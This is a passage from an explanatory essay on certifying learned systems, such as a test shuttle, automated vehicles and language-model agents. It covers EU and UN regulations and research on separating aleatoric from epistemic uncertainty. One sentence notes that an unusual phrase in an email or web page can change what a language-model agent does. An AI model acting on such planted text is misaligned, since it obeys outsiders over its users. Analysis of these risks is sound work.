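These are two points on an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the outcome will exceed each possible value. Under the EPA's companion rule, the department had to calculate many such curves, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the properties of the rock. It had to display the full range of curves and show with 95% statistical confidence that their mean met both limits. Each curve accounts for chance events, such as someone drilling into the site, and the spread between curves corresponds to the width of the shuttle's probability box.

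The EPA certified the repository in 1998. It could examine the models and their input data, but it could not compare the curves with 10,000 years of actual releases. Certifying a shuttle would be easier, because the certifier could compare its predictions with test stops on a wet surface, which take minutes.

### What the rules for learned systems require

A learned system gets its behaviour largely from training on data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Current and proposed European and UN rules for such systems mostly require a figure, a process or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

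| Rule or proposal | Operative words or content | Kind of demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" | A declared figure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | No collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" | Driving tests and an audit | In force since 2021 |
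| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | Suggested limit in "fatalities per hour of operation" | A safety demonstration that includes a figure | In force since 2022 |
| UN draft regulation on automated driving systems | Safety case and safety management system | A safety case and a process | Working party approved the draft in January 2026 |
| EU aviation law on AI | AI Act requirements "shall be taken into account" | An instruction to rule-makers | Amended in July 2026 |
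| European aviation regulator's AI proposal | Specifications for trustworthy AI | Mainly a process, with performance evidence | Consultation opened in November 2025 |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of accuracy that "can be expected", the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, the performance for specific groups of people. The maker of the face-classification program with 90% average accuracy could therefore have to disclose its much higher error rate for darker-skinned women. This is a step towards reporting results separately for each condition, but the articles don't require providers to state how outcomes are spread, how often each condition occurs, or how many tests the figure is based on. They also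 don't prescribe a metric, so a provider could voluntarily declare a full distribution.

None of these accuracy duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and National Law Review reports that the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the date for AI in products already subject to EU safety law is delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. A language-model agent comes under Articles 13 and 15 only if its intended use is high-risk, for example screening job applicants. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models do not require an equivalent accuracy declaration.

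For cars and aircraft, the AI Act leaves the requirements to the laws for those sectors. Under the new aviation wording in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the EU adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. This binds the people writing those rules, and an aircraft maker will have to declare something only if the rules require it.

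For road vehicles, UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Its tests define precisely which collisions are unacceptable. If a slower car cuts in, for instance, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than the closing speed in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35. At 10 m/s, that is about 1.2 seconds. This requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. However, a car that passes the test once could still fail it one time in fifty.

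The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closer to specifying a probability. Manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and a note suggests an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. This matches the WAAS limit numerically, but the note describes it as an aggregate, so safe hours can offset dangerous ones, while the WAAS limit must hold on each approach.

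The UN draft on automated driving systems relies on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of its safety management, tests, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer could include a predictive distribution as evidence in its safety case, and an assessor could question it, but the draft does not require one for approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to asking for a statement about epistemic uncertainty. In its earlier, non-binding guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to give quantified bounds on generalisation. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated confidence, how much worse a model's average error could be on new cases than on the cases its developers have measured. That confidence has the same purpose as the 95% in the rule for aircraft metal, but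 the bound has no counterpart to the 99% because it concerns the average error, not the share of cases in which the error is large. The bound also normally assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### How far the precedents carry over

The rule for aircraft metal works because a producer makes the same alloy by the same controlled process for years and tests pieces from that process. A braking system on a fixed site is fairly similar. A tester can specify the road surface and speed, repeat the stop 300 times, and state a limit for the gap to the obstacle with 95% confidence. Machine learning doesn't prevent this as long as the system, the road and the obstacle stay the same. But a city street has no equivalent of the material specification, and no tester can draw a representative sample of everything a passer-by might do.

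Walter and colleagues call WAAS, which augments satellite navigation, "inherently a non-stationary system". Satellites move, the ionosphere changes, and past behaviour is an uncertain guide to the future. WAAS therefore measures its errors continuously against surveyed positions, and its claim about those errors changes within seconds when conditions change. According to the FAA, in the last quarter of 2025 it broadcast about 1.7 alerts a day because its stated bounds no longer covered a satellite's errors. A driverless car has no surveyed reference to check its estimates against while it drives. It can measure the gap after each stop, but its failure to detect a pedestrian may go unnoticed.

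Designers of a language-model agent also lack a list of dangers comparable to the one for satellite navigation. The main threats to satellite navigation fit on one page, and physics limits how most of them behave. An unusual phrase in an email or a web page could change what the agent does, and no physical law gives the probability or size of the effect. Experts can still write threat models for such an agent, but they have much less basis for agreeing on a probability of 10⁻⁷.

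The mathematics of overbounding is also hard to transfer. Small errors in distance cause small errors in position, in known proportions, whereas a small change in a camera image can switch a car from braking to not braking. Pessimism about one module may not be safe for the whole system, because a false alarm about an obstacle can make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Protection levels therefore transfer most naturally to learned systems that estimate position, such as camera-based landing aids, rather than to claims about everything a vehicle might do.

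Another advantage of WAAS is that the pilot can use a less demanding procedure when its protection level is too large. The FAA measures the resulting loss of availability. In the last quarter of 2025, the 35 m service was available 100% of the time in Atlanta and 98.93% of the time in Barrow, Alaska. Similarly, a shuttle can stay in its depot when its predicted contact rate is too high. But a car already travelling at motorway speed when fog comes down needs a fallback manoeuvre, which the claim would also have to cover.

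Software updates are probably the largest practical obstacle. A newer part of the handbook for aircraft metals addresses a similar problem, in materials such as 3D-printed alloys, whose strength depends heavily on how each manufacturer makes them. Battelle stresses that the handbook needs a larger sample for these materials, and that users of the values must provide further evidence that their own process makes good material and good parts. A software company changes its process with every release. If the shuttle's maker updated the software monthly and repeated all 300 wet and 300 dry stops each time, it would need 7,200 test stops a year to maintain a claim about one manoeuvre on one kind of site. It could reuse old results only by showing that an update had not changed the braking behaviour, which is much harder after retraining a model than after editing one line of code.

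## What separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty?

The rule for aircraft metal can separate the two kinds of uncertainty because everyone involved agrees on what a piece is and what the tests measure. Without such agreement, the same uncertainty can count as aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another, and a manufacturer could pick whichever label makes its product look better.

### From dice to neural networks

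Probability has had two meanings for as long as people have calculated it. In the chapter *Duality* of *The Emergence of Probability*, Hacking (2006) dates the modern concept to the decade around 1660. In those years the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from records of deaths, using numbers that describe how often something happens. Leibniz, then a law student, thought of applying numerical probabilities to legal problems, where they measure how strongly to believe something that either happened or didn't.

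Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, notes that critics have found similar ideas of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, so the date is open to dispute. The two meanings are still easy to confuse. In her example, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain could mean that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past, or that the forecasters are 70% certain it will rain. A shuttle maker's "2.3% chance of contact" is ambiguous in the same way.

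Structural safety engineers turned the distinction into a practical tool. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (engineers' usual term for aleatoric) if not. The label therefore reflects a judgement about whether someone could reduce the uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that mislabelling is dangerous in practice, because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other.

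Suppose the shuttle's mean gap on wet roads is either 2 m or 1.5 m, with equal probability, so that the chance of contact is either 2.3% or 6.7%. For any single wet stop, the chance is the average of the two, 4.5%. If 100 stops each had an independent 4.5% chance, the probability of ten or more contacts would be about 1.4%. But all 100 stops share the same unknown mean, so the probability is actually about 6.6%. An operator who treated uncertainty about the mean as independent variation between stops would underestimate the risk of ten or more contacts by a factor of more than four.

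Machine-learning researchers adopted both terms. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability, as for the coin, but a dictionary would settle what the word means. They add that the difference may not matter to someone who has to answer at once. It does matter to a certifier, who can decline, wait or look for more information.

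In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". They trained a neural network to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. When they used four times as many training images, the network's average epistemic variance on similar images fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while its aleatoric variance hardly changed (from 0.51 to 0.49).

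### A friction sensor changes the label

Measuring another variable can reduce uncertainty, as can collecting more data. On a wet road, the shuttle's gap has a standard deviation of 1 m, which we have so far counted as aleatoric. Suppose the manufacturer fits a sensor that measures the road's friction before each run. At average wet-road friction, the mean gap is still 2 m, and it shrinks by 0.8 m for each standard deviation that friction falls. At any given friction reading, the gap's standard deviation is only 0.6 m.

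The chance of contact is then about 0.04% at average friction, 2.3% at one standard deviation below average, and 25% at two. Over all wet runs, the chance is still 2.3%, because the variances add up to the old total (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The brakes and the weather haven't changed, but an operator can now predict much of the variation that used to look random and keep the shuttle in its depot on the slipperiest days. Premium selection of aircraft metal, which tests a specimen of each item, works the same way.

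Aleatoric spread therefore always depends on the information available. It is 1 m for someone who knows only that the road is wet, and 0.6 m for someone who also has the friction reading. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's remark that the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

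According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, adding a feature, such as the sensor's reading, generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data. Of the manufacturer's 300 wet test stops, only about seven would have had friction two or more standard deviations below average. The claim for the most dangerous surfaces would depend on those seven stops and on the assumption that the gap shrinks linearly.

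In a conversation with a language model, the same uncertainty can change from aleatoric to epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a chatbot that receives an ambiguous request. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty about the right answer cannot be reduced, so it is aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic.

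### A manufacturer who tests only on dry roads

Kendall and Gal's definition doesn't specify which data would be enough to remove epistemic uncertainty. They make an exception for images unlike the training set, where their measurements are mixed. They trained another network to label the parts of road scenes and then showed it indoor scenes. Quadrupling the road data did not lower its epistemic uncertainty about the indoor images, which went from 10.9 to 11.8 on their scale, compared with 1.4 for road scenes. In the same kind of test, however, the distance-estimating network's epistemic uncertainty fell from 15.0 to 4.87.

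Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in some cases no amount of the same data can help. The proof uses a very small invented world:

1. There are two regions, 0 and 1. A hidden quantity *J* is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and never changes.
2. In region 0, every result is a fresh toss of a fair coin, whatever the value of *J*.
3. In region 1, every result equals *J*.
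4. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a result in region 1.

With no data, the two possible answers are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Results from region 0 are coin tosses independent of *J*, so even a million of them don't reduce that uncertainty, while a single result from region 1 reveals *J* and removes the uncertainty entirely.

Researchers commonly split the total uncertainty about a result *Y*, given data *D*, as follows:

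*H*(*Y* | *D*) = *H*(*Y* | *J*, *D*) + *I*(*J*; *Y* | *D*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right, called aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew *J*. The second, the mutual information, is called epistemic uncertainty and is how much learning *J* would reduce the uncertainty. In Young's world the first term is zero and the second is one bit, however large *D* is. The usual formula therefore classes all the uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as vanishing with more training data, and by that definition none of the uncertainty is epistemic. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition.

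Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, but then nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data they could obtain. Young also grants that earlier writers had made the conceptual point, and claims only the proof as new.

For the shuttle, region 0 is a dry road and region 1 is a wet one. Suppose a brake setting that operates only in the wet either works, giving a mean gap of 2 m, or fails, so that the shuttle slides on and the mean gap is −4 m. The scatter is 1 m in either case. Dry stops never involve the setting, so neither three hundred nor three million of them would show whether it works. A single wet stop would show which case is true about 99.9% of the time. Young's result divides this manufacturer's uncertainty into three kinds.

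| Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it | Example for the dry-road manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No further tests, as long as the model and measurements stay the same | How far the next dry stop will fall from the dry-road mean |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The exact mean gap on dry roads |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Whether the brake setting works in the wet |

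A manufacturer who reports one epistemic figure has merged the second and third rows, although they call for different actions, which Young describes as collecting more data and collecting different data. More of the same data can raise the epistemic term. In a related example with continuous outcomes, going from 2 to 32 observations in the tested region increased it by about a quarter, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (another unit of entropy). The extra data could not show which of the two hypotheses was true, but they made each one's predictions more precise, so the disagreement between them accounted for more of the remaining uncertainty.

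The two-region world is an extreme case. If even a small share of the tests comes from the second region, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but Young shows that a programme of *n* tests hardly reduces it unless that share is at least roughly 1 in *n*. For example, if one stop in a thousand were wet, a programme of 300 stops would have a 74% chance of including no wet stop. One observation is also enough only for a coarse question. Telling a wet-road mean of 2 m from one of 1.5 m, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 44 wet stops.

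Real stops on a dry surface provide some evidence about stops on a wet one, since the shuttle uses the same brakes and engineers know roughly how water reduces friction. But a manufacturer who relies on this evidence is using a model of how the two surfaces are related, and dry tests cannot check that model.

### Two words for several quantities

Young keeps the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and adds another category. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace both terms in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). They wrote Kendall and Gal's descriptions as formulas and found that each term referred to several different quantities.

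"Aleatoric uncertainty", for example, could mean the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, the spread a model would still predict after unlimited data, or the model's present estimate of that spread. For the shuttle, these could easily differ. If the manufacturer wets its test track evenly with hoses, the gaps might scatter by 0.7 m on the track but by 1 m in real rain. A model trained on the track would converge to 0.7 m, however many stops it learned from. "Epistemic uncertainty" could mean doubt about a model's internal parameters, or how much its predictions would sharpen with more data. These differ too, because many parameters may have no effect on the prediction that matters.

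The ICLR Blogposts article describes a case where two accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty give opposite answers. A learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one under which an event is certain and one under which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but near its minimum if it depends on how many remain. The dry-road manufacturer is in nearly this position, with one hypothesis in which the brakes work and another in which they fail. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty fully, still finds substantial variation in how researchers define epistemic uncertainty.

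Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each action under each possible outcome. The decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss, and that minimum is the measure of uncertainty. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the measure is the variance. If the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the measure is entropy. The reducible part is how much further data is expected to lower the loss. To calculate it, the decision-maker must also specify how the model learns and how the new data will be collected.

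A site owner must decide whether to admit the shuttle for 100 wet approaches, again with equal odds that the mean gap is 2 m or 1.5 m. Each contact costs her €1,000, and refusing the shuttle costs €4,000 in lost service. Admitting it would cost €2,300 on average in the better case and €6,700 in the worse, or €4,500 overall, so she refuses and expects to lose €4,000. If wet tests first established which mean is right, she would admit the shuttle in the better case and refuse it in the worse, for an expected loss of €3,150. The reducible part is therefore €850, which is also the most she should pay for the tests. Dry tests that gave no information about the wet-road mean would not reduce her expected loss.

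If refusal cost only €1,000, she would refuse in both cases, so the wet tests would be worth nothing to her, even though she would know just as little about the brakes. The decision-based measure captures this dependence on the cost of refusal, which ordinary talk of epistemic uncertainty leaves out.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to supply the loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard, and that it is usually impossible to calculate what unlimited data would reveal. They advise estimating the gain from a realistic amount of data instead. Supplying the loss is harder for a certifier, because the owners covered by one approval have different losses and the certifier has no good reason to impose any one of them. The certifier can still require the distributions and an account of which tests could change them, since every owner needs both for her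 own calculation.

### Is it enough to name the model?

Many engineers see no need to abandon the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, still regard accurate modelling of both kinds as critical, and the ICLR Blogposts article advises keeping the terms but defining them at each use. On this view, once an analyst has specified the model and the obtainable data, each uncertainty belongs clearly to one kind or the other, and this classification shows where more work would help.

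Estimating earthquake risk is a hard case for this reply. A US expert committee recommended that every seismic study separate the two kinds of uncertainty and display the epistemic part in full. A panel reviewed this advice in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* and was unconvinced. One legitimate model assumes earthquakes strike at random across a region, which makes most of the uncertainty aleatoric. Another describes individual faults whose number, position and stress are uncertain, which makes much more of it epistemic. Since little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard, but their medians and the curves that display epistemic uncertainty differ greatly. A decision based on the median or a percentile therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

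*Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* describes the same effect in a calculation of the probability of a leak. Treating a different variable as the epistemic one left the mean unchanged but gave very different upper and lower bounds.

A shuttle maker could exploit this. If it describes friction as varying from one wet stop to the next, the contact rate is 2.3%. If it instead describes friction as a fixed but unmeasured property of each site, the mean rate over sites is still 2.3%, but the median site has a rate of 0.04%, and one site in forty has a rate above 23%. It could then publish the median and advertise a figure more than fifty times lower without improving anything, even while openly stating which model it used.

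Naming the model is therefore not enough, but tests can show which of the two descriptions of friction is closer to the truth. If friction belongs to the site, repeated stops at one site will give similar gaps, and the differences will appear between sites. A few stops at each of several sites would be enough to check this. The result matters to operators because, if friction does belong to the site, a few sites would have most of the contacts, which is the dependence that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned about. The reply works if the manufacturer also has to state, and test, which unknown quantities stay the same from one stop to the next.

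The National Academies panel would let the distinction affect a decision only if relevant evidence might emerge during a project's life. Otherwise, it would decide on the mean alone. A rational person's bet on a coin, for example, should be the same just before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and just after it, when the coin has landed out of sight and the uncertainty is epistemic. If new evidence could move the mean, the decision should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building costs far more than a favourable revision would save. The site owner with the 2% limit is in a similar position. The mean estimate for her half-wet site may be 1.1% today, but if later tests put the wet-road mean at 1.5 m, the rate would rise to 3.3% and she would have to withdraw a service that people had come to rely on.

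Some doubts cannot be expressed within any named model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls these ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model's categories fit the problem. The shuttle's claim divides roads into dry and wet, but a road covered in damp leaves may behave like neither. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise consider it impractical to quantify uncertainty about the choice of model class. A certifier can ask what the manufacturer has left out, but should not expect a probability for it.

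### What the manufacturer should have to name

Before accepting a split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, a certifier should require the manufacturer to name the information on which each probability depends. For the shuttle, the manufacturer should say whether the 2.3% applies to any wet road or to a wet road with a particular friction reading. It should also name the unknown quantities that stay the same across a site, a vehicle or the whole fleet, and give the test results that support this claim. If it summarises its uncertainty about a rate in one figure, that figure should be the mean, which does not change when someone relabels a variable.

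For each operating condition, the claim should state how many tests the manufacturer has and how it obtained them, including whether the water came from rain or a hose. It should also name the data that would reduce each remaining uncertainty. More wet stops on the same track would narrow the range for that track's wet-road mean, but only stops in real rain would show whether the track is a fair substitute. The manufacturer might write that no planned test or sensor would reduce the 0.6 m of scatter that remains at a given friction reading, and it would have to revise that entry if it later fitted a better sensor. A manufacturer that had tested only on dry roads would have to report zero wet stops, and could not remedy that with more dry stops.

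## Can the two be measured separately in a learned system?

Counting wet stops describes a whole test programme, but developers of learned systems can also attach two numbers to each prediction, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty. If those numbers were reliable, a certifier could use them to see where more testing would help. The formulas are simple, and most of the difficulty is in their inputs.

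### Two ways to divide the total

Suppose the manufacturer has made only 25 wet stops, with an average gap of 2 m, and knows that single stops scatter with a standard deviation of 1 m. The average then has a standard error of 0.2 m (1/√25). If *Y* is the next gap and *μ* is the true mean, the variances add up:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *μ*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *μ*]) = 1.00 + 0.04 = 1.04 m²

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part.

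The epistemic part is only about 4% of the total, but it matters a great deal for safety. A true mean two standard errors above or below 2 m would give a contact probability of 0.8% or 5.5%. A certifier who saw only the 4% might conclude that more tests were pointless. (The box in the specimen claim gave a similar range from 300 stops, because it left the standard deviation uncertain too and set its limits cautiously.)

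For a binary outcome such as contact, researchers usually divide the entropy instead. They collect the probabilities that several plausible models give for the same case. The entropy of the averaged probability is the total uncertainty, and the average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part. The remainder, the epistemic part, is the mutual information from Young's two-region world.

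| Probability of contact from two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average is 50% in both rows, so the total uncertainty is the same. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first row to several doctors who are each too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

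Mutual information assigns 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty to the learner torn between "certain" and "impossible", the case on which definitions already disagreed, but only 0.28 bits to a learner who considers all contact probabilities from 0% to 100% equally plausible. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several objections and uses the variance of the predicted probability instead, although variance ranks these two learners in the same order (0.25 against 0.08). Heiss and colleagues take the pragmatic view that both learners have very high epistemic uncertainty and that it seldom matters which has more.

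### Where the numbers come from

A trained network normally gives one prediction, so engineers need some way of getting the rest.

The simplest addition is a second output. The network gives a prediction *m* and a variance *v*, and for each training example with result *y*, training minimises

(*y* − *m*)² / (2*v*) + ½ ln *v*

A large *v* shrinks the first term and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when *v* equals the average squared error. Kendall and Gal obtained their aleatoric figures for photographs this way. The method assumes that errors are normally distributed and that *m* is the true mean. Suppose the true mean gap is 1.5 m on half the wet roads and 2.5 m on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 m on each, and the network is too simple to tell them apart. It will predict 2 m everywhere and learn a variance of 1.25 m² instead of 1.00 m².

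*Position*, a 2025 paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci on uncertainty in language-model agents, discusses a similar case, a straight line fitted to a curve. Some researchers call the excess variance aleatoric because more data would not remove it, and others call it epistemic because a better model would.

A variance output does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Engineers usually estimate that with an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The spread between the networks' predictions is the epistemic estimate. Dropout sampling takes less computation. It uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units each time it makes a prediction, so twenty passes give twenty slightly different answers.

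Both methods assume that this spread resembles the spread of models that are plausible given the data, but there is no general reason why it should. Heiss and colleagues point out that an ensemble's diversity depends on its learning rate, its batch size and whether each network sees all the data or a random resample, and that engineers usually choose these settings without considering diversity.

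An evidential network estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in a single pass. To predict contact or no contact, it outputs two numbers that work like counts of evidence. Outputs of 5 and 5 mean a contact probability of 50%, give or take 15 percentage points, while 500 and 500 mean 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The method assumes that the network can learn how much evidence it has from examples that each show only one outcome. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that training by minimising a loss does not reward faithful estimates of that amount.

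Other systems output a set of distributions, for example every contact probability from 1% to 6%. The width of the set represents the epistemic uncertainty. The shuttle's probability box is one such set, which the manufacturer calculated from test stops. When a network produces the set, the user has to assume that it contains the true distribution.

### Nineteen methods on the same photographs

If the epistemic and aleatoric estimates measured different things, an image could score high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) checked how often this happens by rebuilding 19 methods and testing them on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, produce a range of predictions whose uncertainty the entropy formula can divide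 into the two estimates.

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the twelve carried nearly the same information. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation between the two is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so a model has less experience of the images whose labels are most random. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. However, the Mahalanobis method was tuned on the same kind of corrupted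 images that the benchmark used to test it, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was one level stronger.

The aleatoric estimates were also not very accurate. The benchmark compared them with how much people disagreed when labelling the same photographs, and the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for nearly all methods.

Kirchhof and colleagues use these results to argue that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be split exactly. They add a reason that doesn't depend on any benchmark, which is that someone who knows little about a case also knows little about how much its outcomes vary. For instance, the manufacturer that has tested only on dry roads has never seen how much stopping distances vary on wet ones, so its aleatoric figure for wet roads is a guess. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from a practical task, such as deciding when to decline a request, and choosing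 the estimate that works best for it. They grant that the distinction still helps developers choose what training data to collect.

### Tests with a known answer

Mucsányi and colleagues had to infer the true amounts of uncertainty from human labels and altered images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built data for which they could calculate these amounts. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets and replaced the outputs with values from random functions plus noise, both of known type. They could then calculate, for any training sample, how much a perfect learner would still not know.

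In these tests, the true aleatoric and epistemic variances had an average rank correlation of 0.42, because some inputs are both noisy and poorly covered by the training data. An ordinary ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, close to the true value, while an evidential network's had 0.57. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the excess correlation is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least if epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible functions. Their tests covered numerical predictions and the earlier benchmark covered classification, so both findings could hold.

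But two estimates can differ and still be wrong. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true value ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods. The true epistemic value included the predictor's own systematic error, which most methods largely missed. For example, five networks that are all too simple for a task can give nearly the same wrong answer.

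Developers often validate an epistemic estimate by checking that it rises on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained methods on white wines and scored how well each one's epistemic estimate picked out red wines (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A Gaussian-process model that had been one of the two most accurate methods scored 0.979. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, so the researchers repeated the test with reds and whites matched for distance from the training data. The same model's score fell to 0.534, and an ensemble came first with 0.666. A manufacturer could therefore make either method look better by choosing the test.

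Language models pose a further problem because many requests have more than one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that existing uncertainty estimators work well on unambiguous questions but perform almost at random on ambiguous ones. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries are ambiguous in this way. Validating an estimator only on quiz questions with one answer may therefore give a certifier little evidence about how it will perform in an agent's ordinary work.

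### When all the networks agree

Ensembles did comparatively well in these tests, but their members can also come to agree while epistemic uncertainty remains. Young shows this in a noisier version of the two-region world, where results in region 1 match the hidden quantity *J* 90% of the time. Data from region 0 contain no information about *J*, so the correct prediction for region 1 is 50%, and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats regardless of training time.

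Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Early in training, their disagreement implied an epistemic uncertainty of 0.231 nats. After 3,000 times as much training, it implied 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value. A prediction of 50% minimises the average loss, so every network converged on it. Once all eight give 50%, the entropy formula classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, as in the first row of the table above. The formula would give the right answer only if half the networks gave 10% and the other half 90%, but successful training removes that spread.

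Young proves that this happens whenever one prediction is best and training reliably finds it. A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which many different settings of a model fit the data perfectly. Young's example is a linear model with 60 weights and 20 observations. Training never alters the combinations of weights that the data leave undetermined, so those keep their random starting values. The ensemble's variance at a new input is then

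*α*² × *g*

where *α* is the scale of the starting weights and *g* depends on how far the new input lies outside what the data cover. The true epistemic variance is *τ*² × *g*, where *τ* is how widely the real weights could plausibly vary. The two match only if *α* happens to equal *τ*. Experiments with 256 models per ensemble agreed with the formula to within a median error of 1.9%.

A manufacturer could therefore cut its reported epistemic variance to a quarter by halving one number in the training code, with the same data and knowledge. Practical ensembles fall between Young's two cases, so the theorems don't give the size of the error in, say, a car's pedestrian detector. But neither the formula for the collapse nor the one for the inflation contains the true epistemic uncertainty. Checking calibration would not expose the first problem, because the networks' 50% predictions come true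 half the time.

The number of networks in an ensemble also limits how much uncertainty the entropy formula can count as epistemic. Suppose four networks in an ensemble of five give a contact probability of zero, and the fifth gives 1%. All the uncertainty comes from one network differing from the others, but the formula counts 78% of it as aleatoric. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an outcome with two possibilities, no other five predictions with the same total could give a larger epistemic share. With 20 networks, the largest possible share in this example would rise from 22% to 42%.

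The limit is tightest when the predictions are confident, as a good vehicle's predictions should be most of the time. Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers of increasing size. The epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest models, which had about 41 million parameters, ten times as many as the smallest. They describe the mathematical limit as one of several causes of this fall. A developer could therefore report a smaller epistemic share by moving to a larger model, without collecting any new data.

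### Attempts at repair

JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adjusts a finished ensemble with two constants. Each network *i* produces raw scores *f*ᵢ, which it converts into probabilities. If *f̄* is the average of these scores over all the networks, the adjusted scores are

[(1 − *c*₂) *f̄* + *c*₂ *f*ᵢ] / *c*₁

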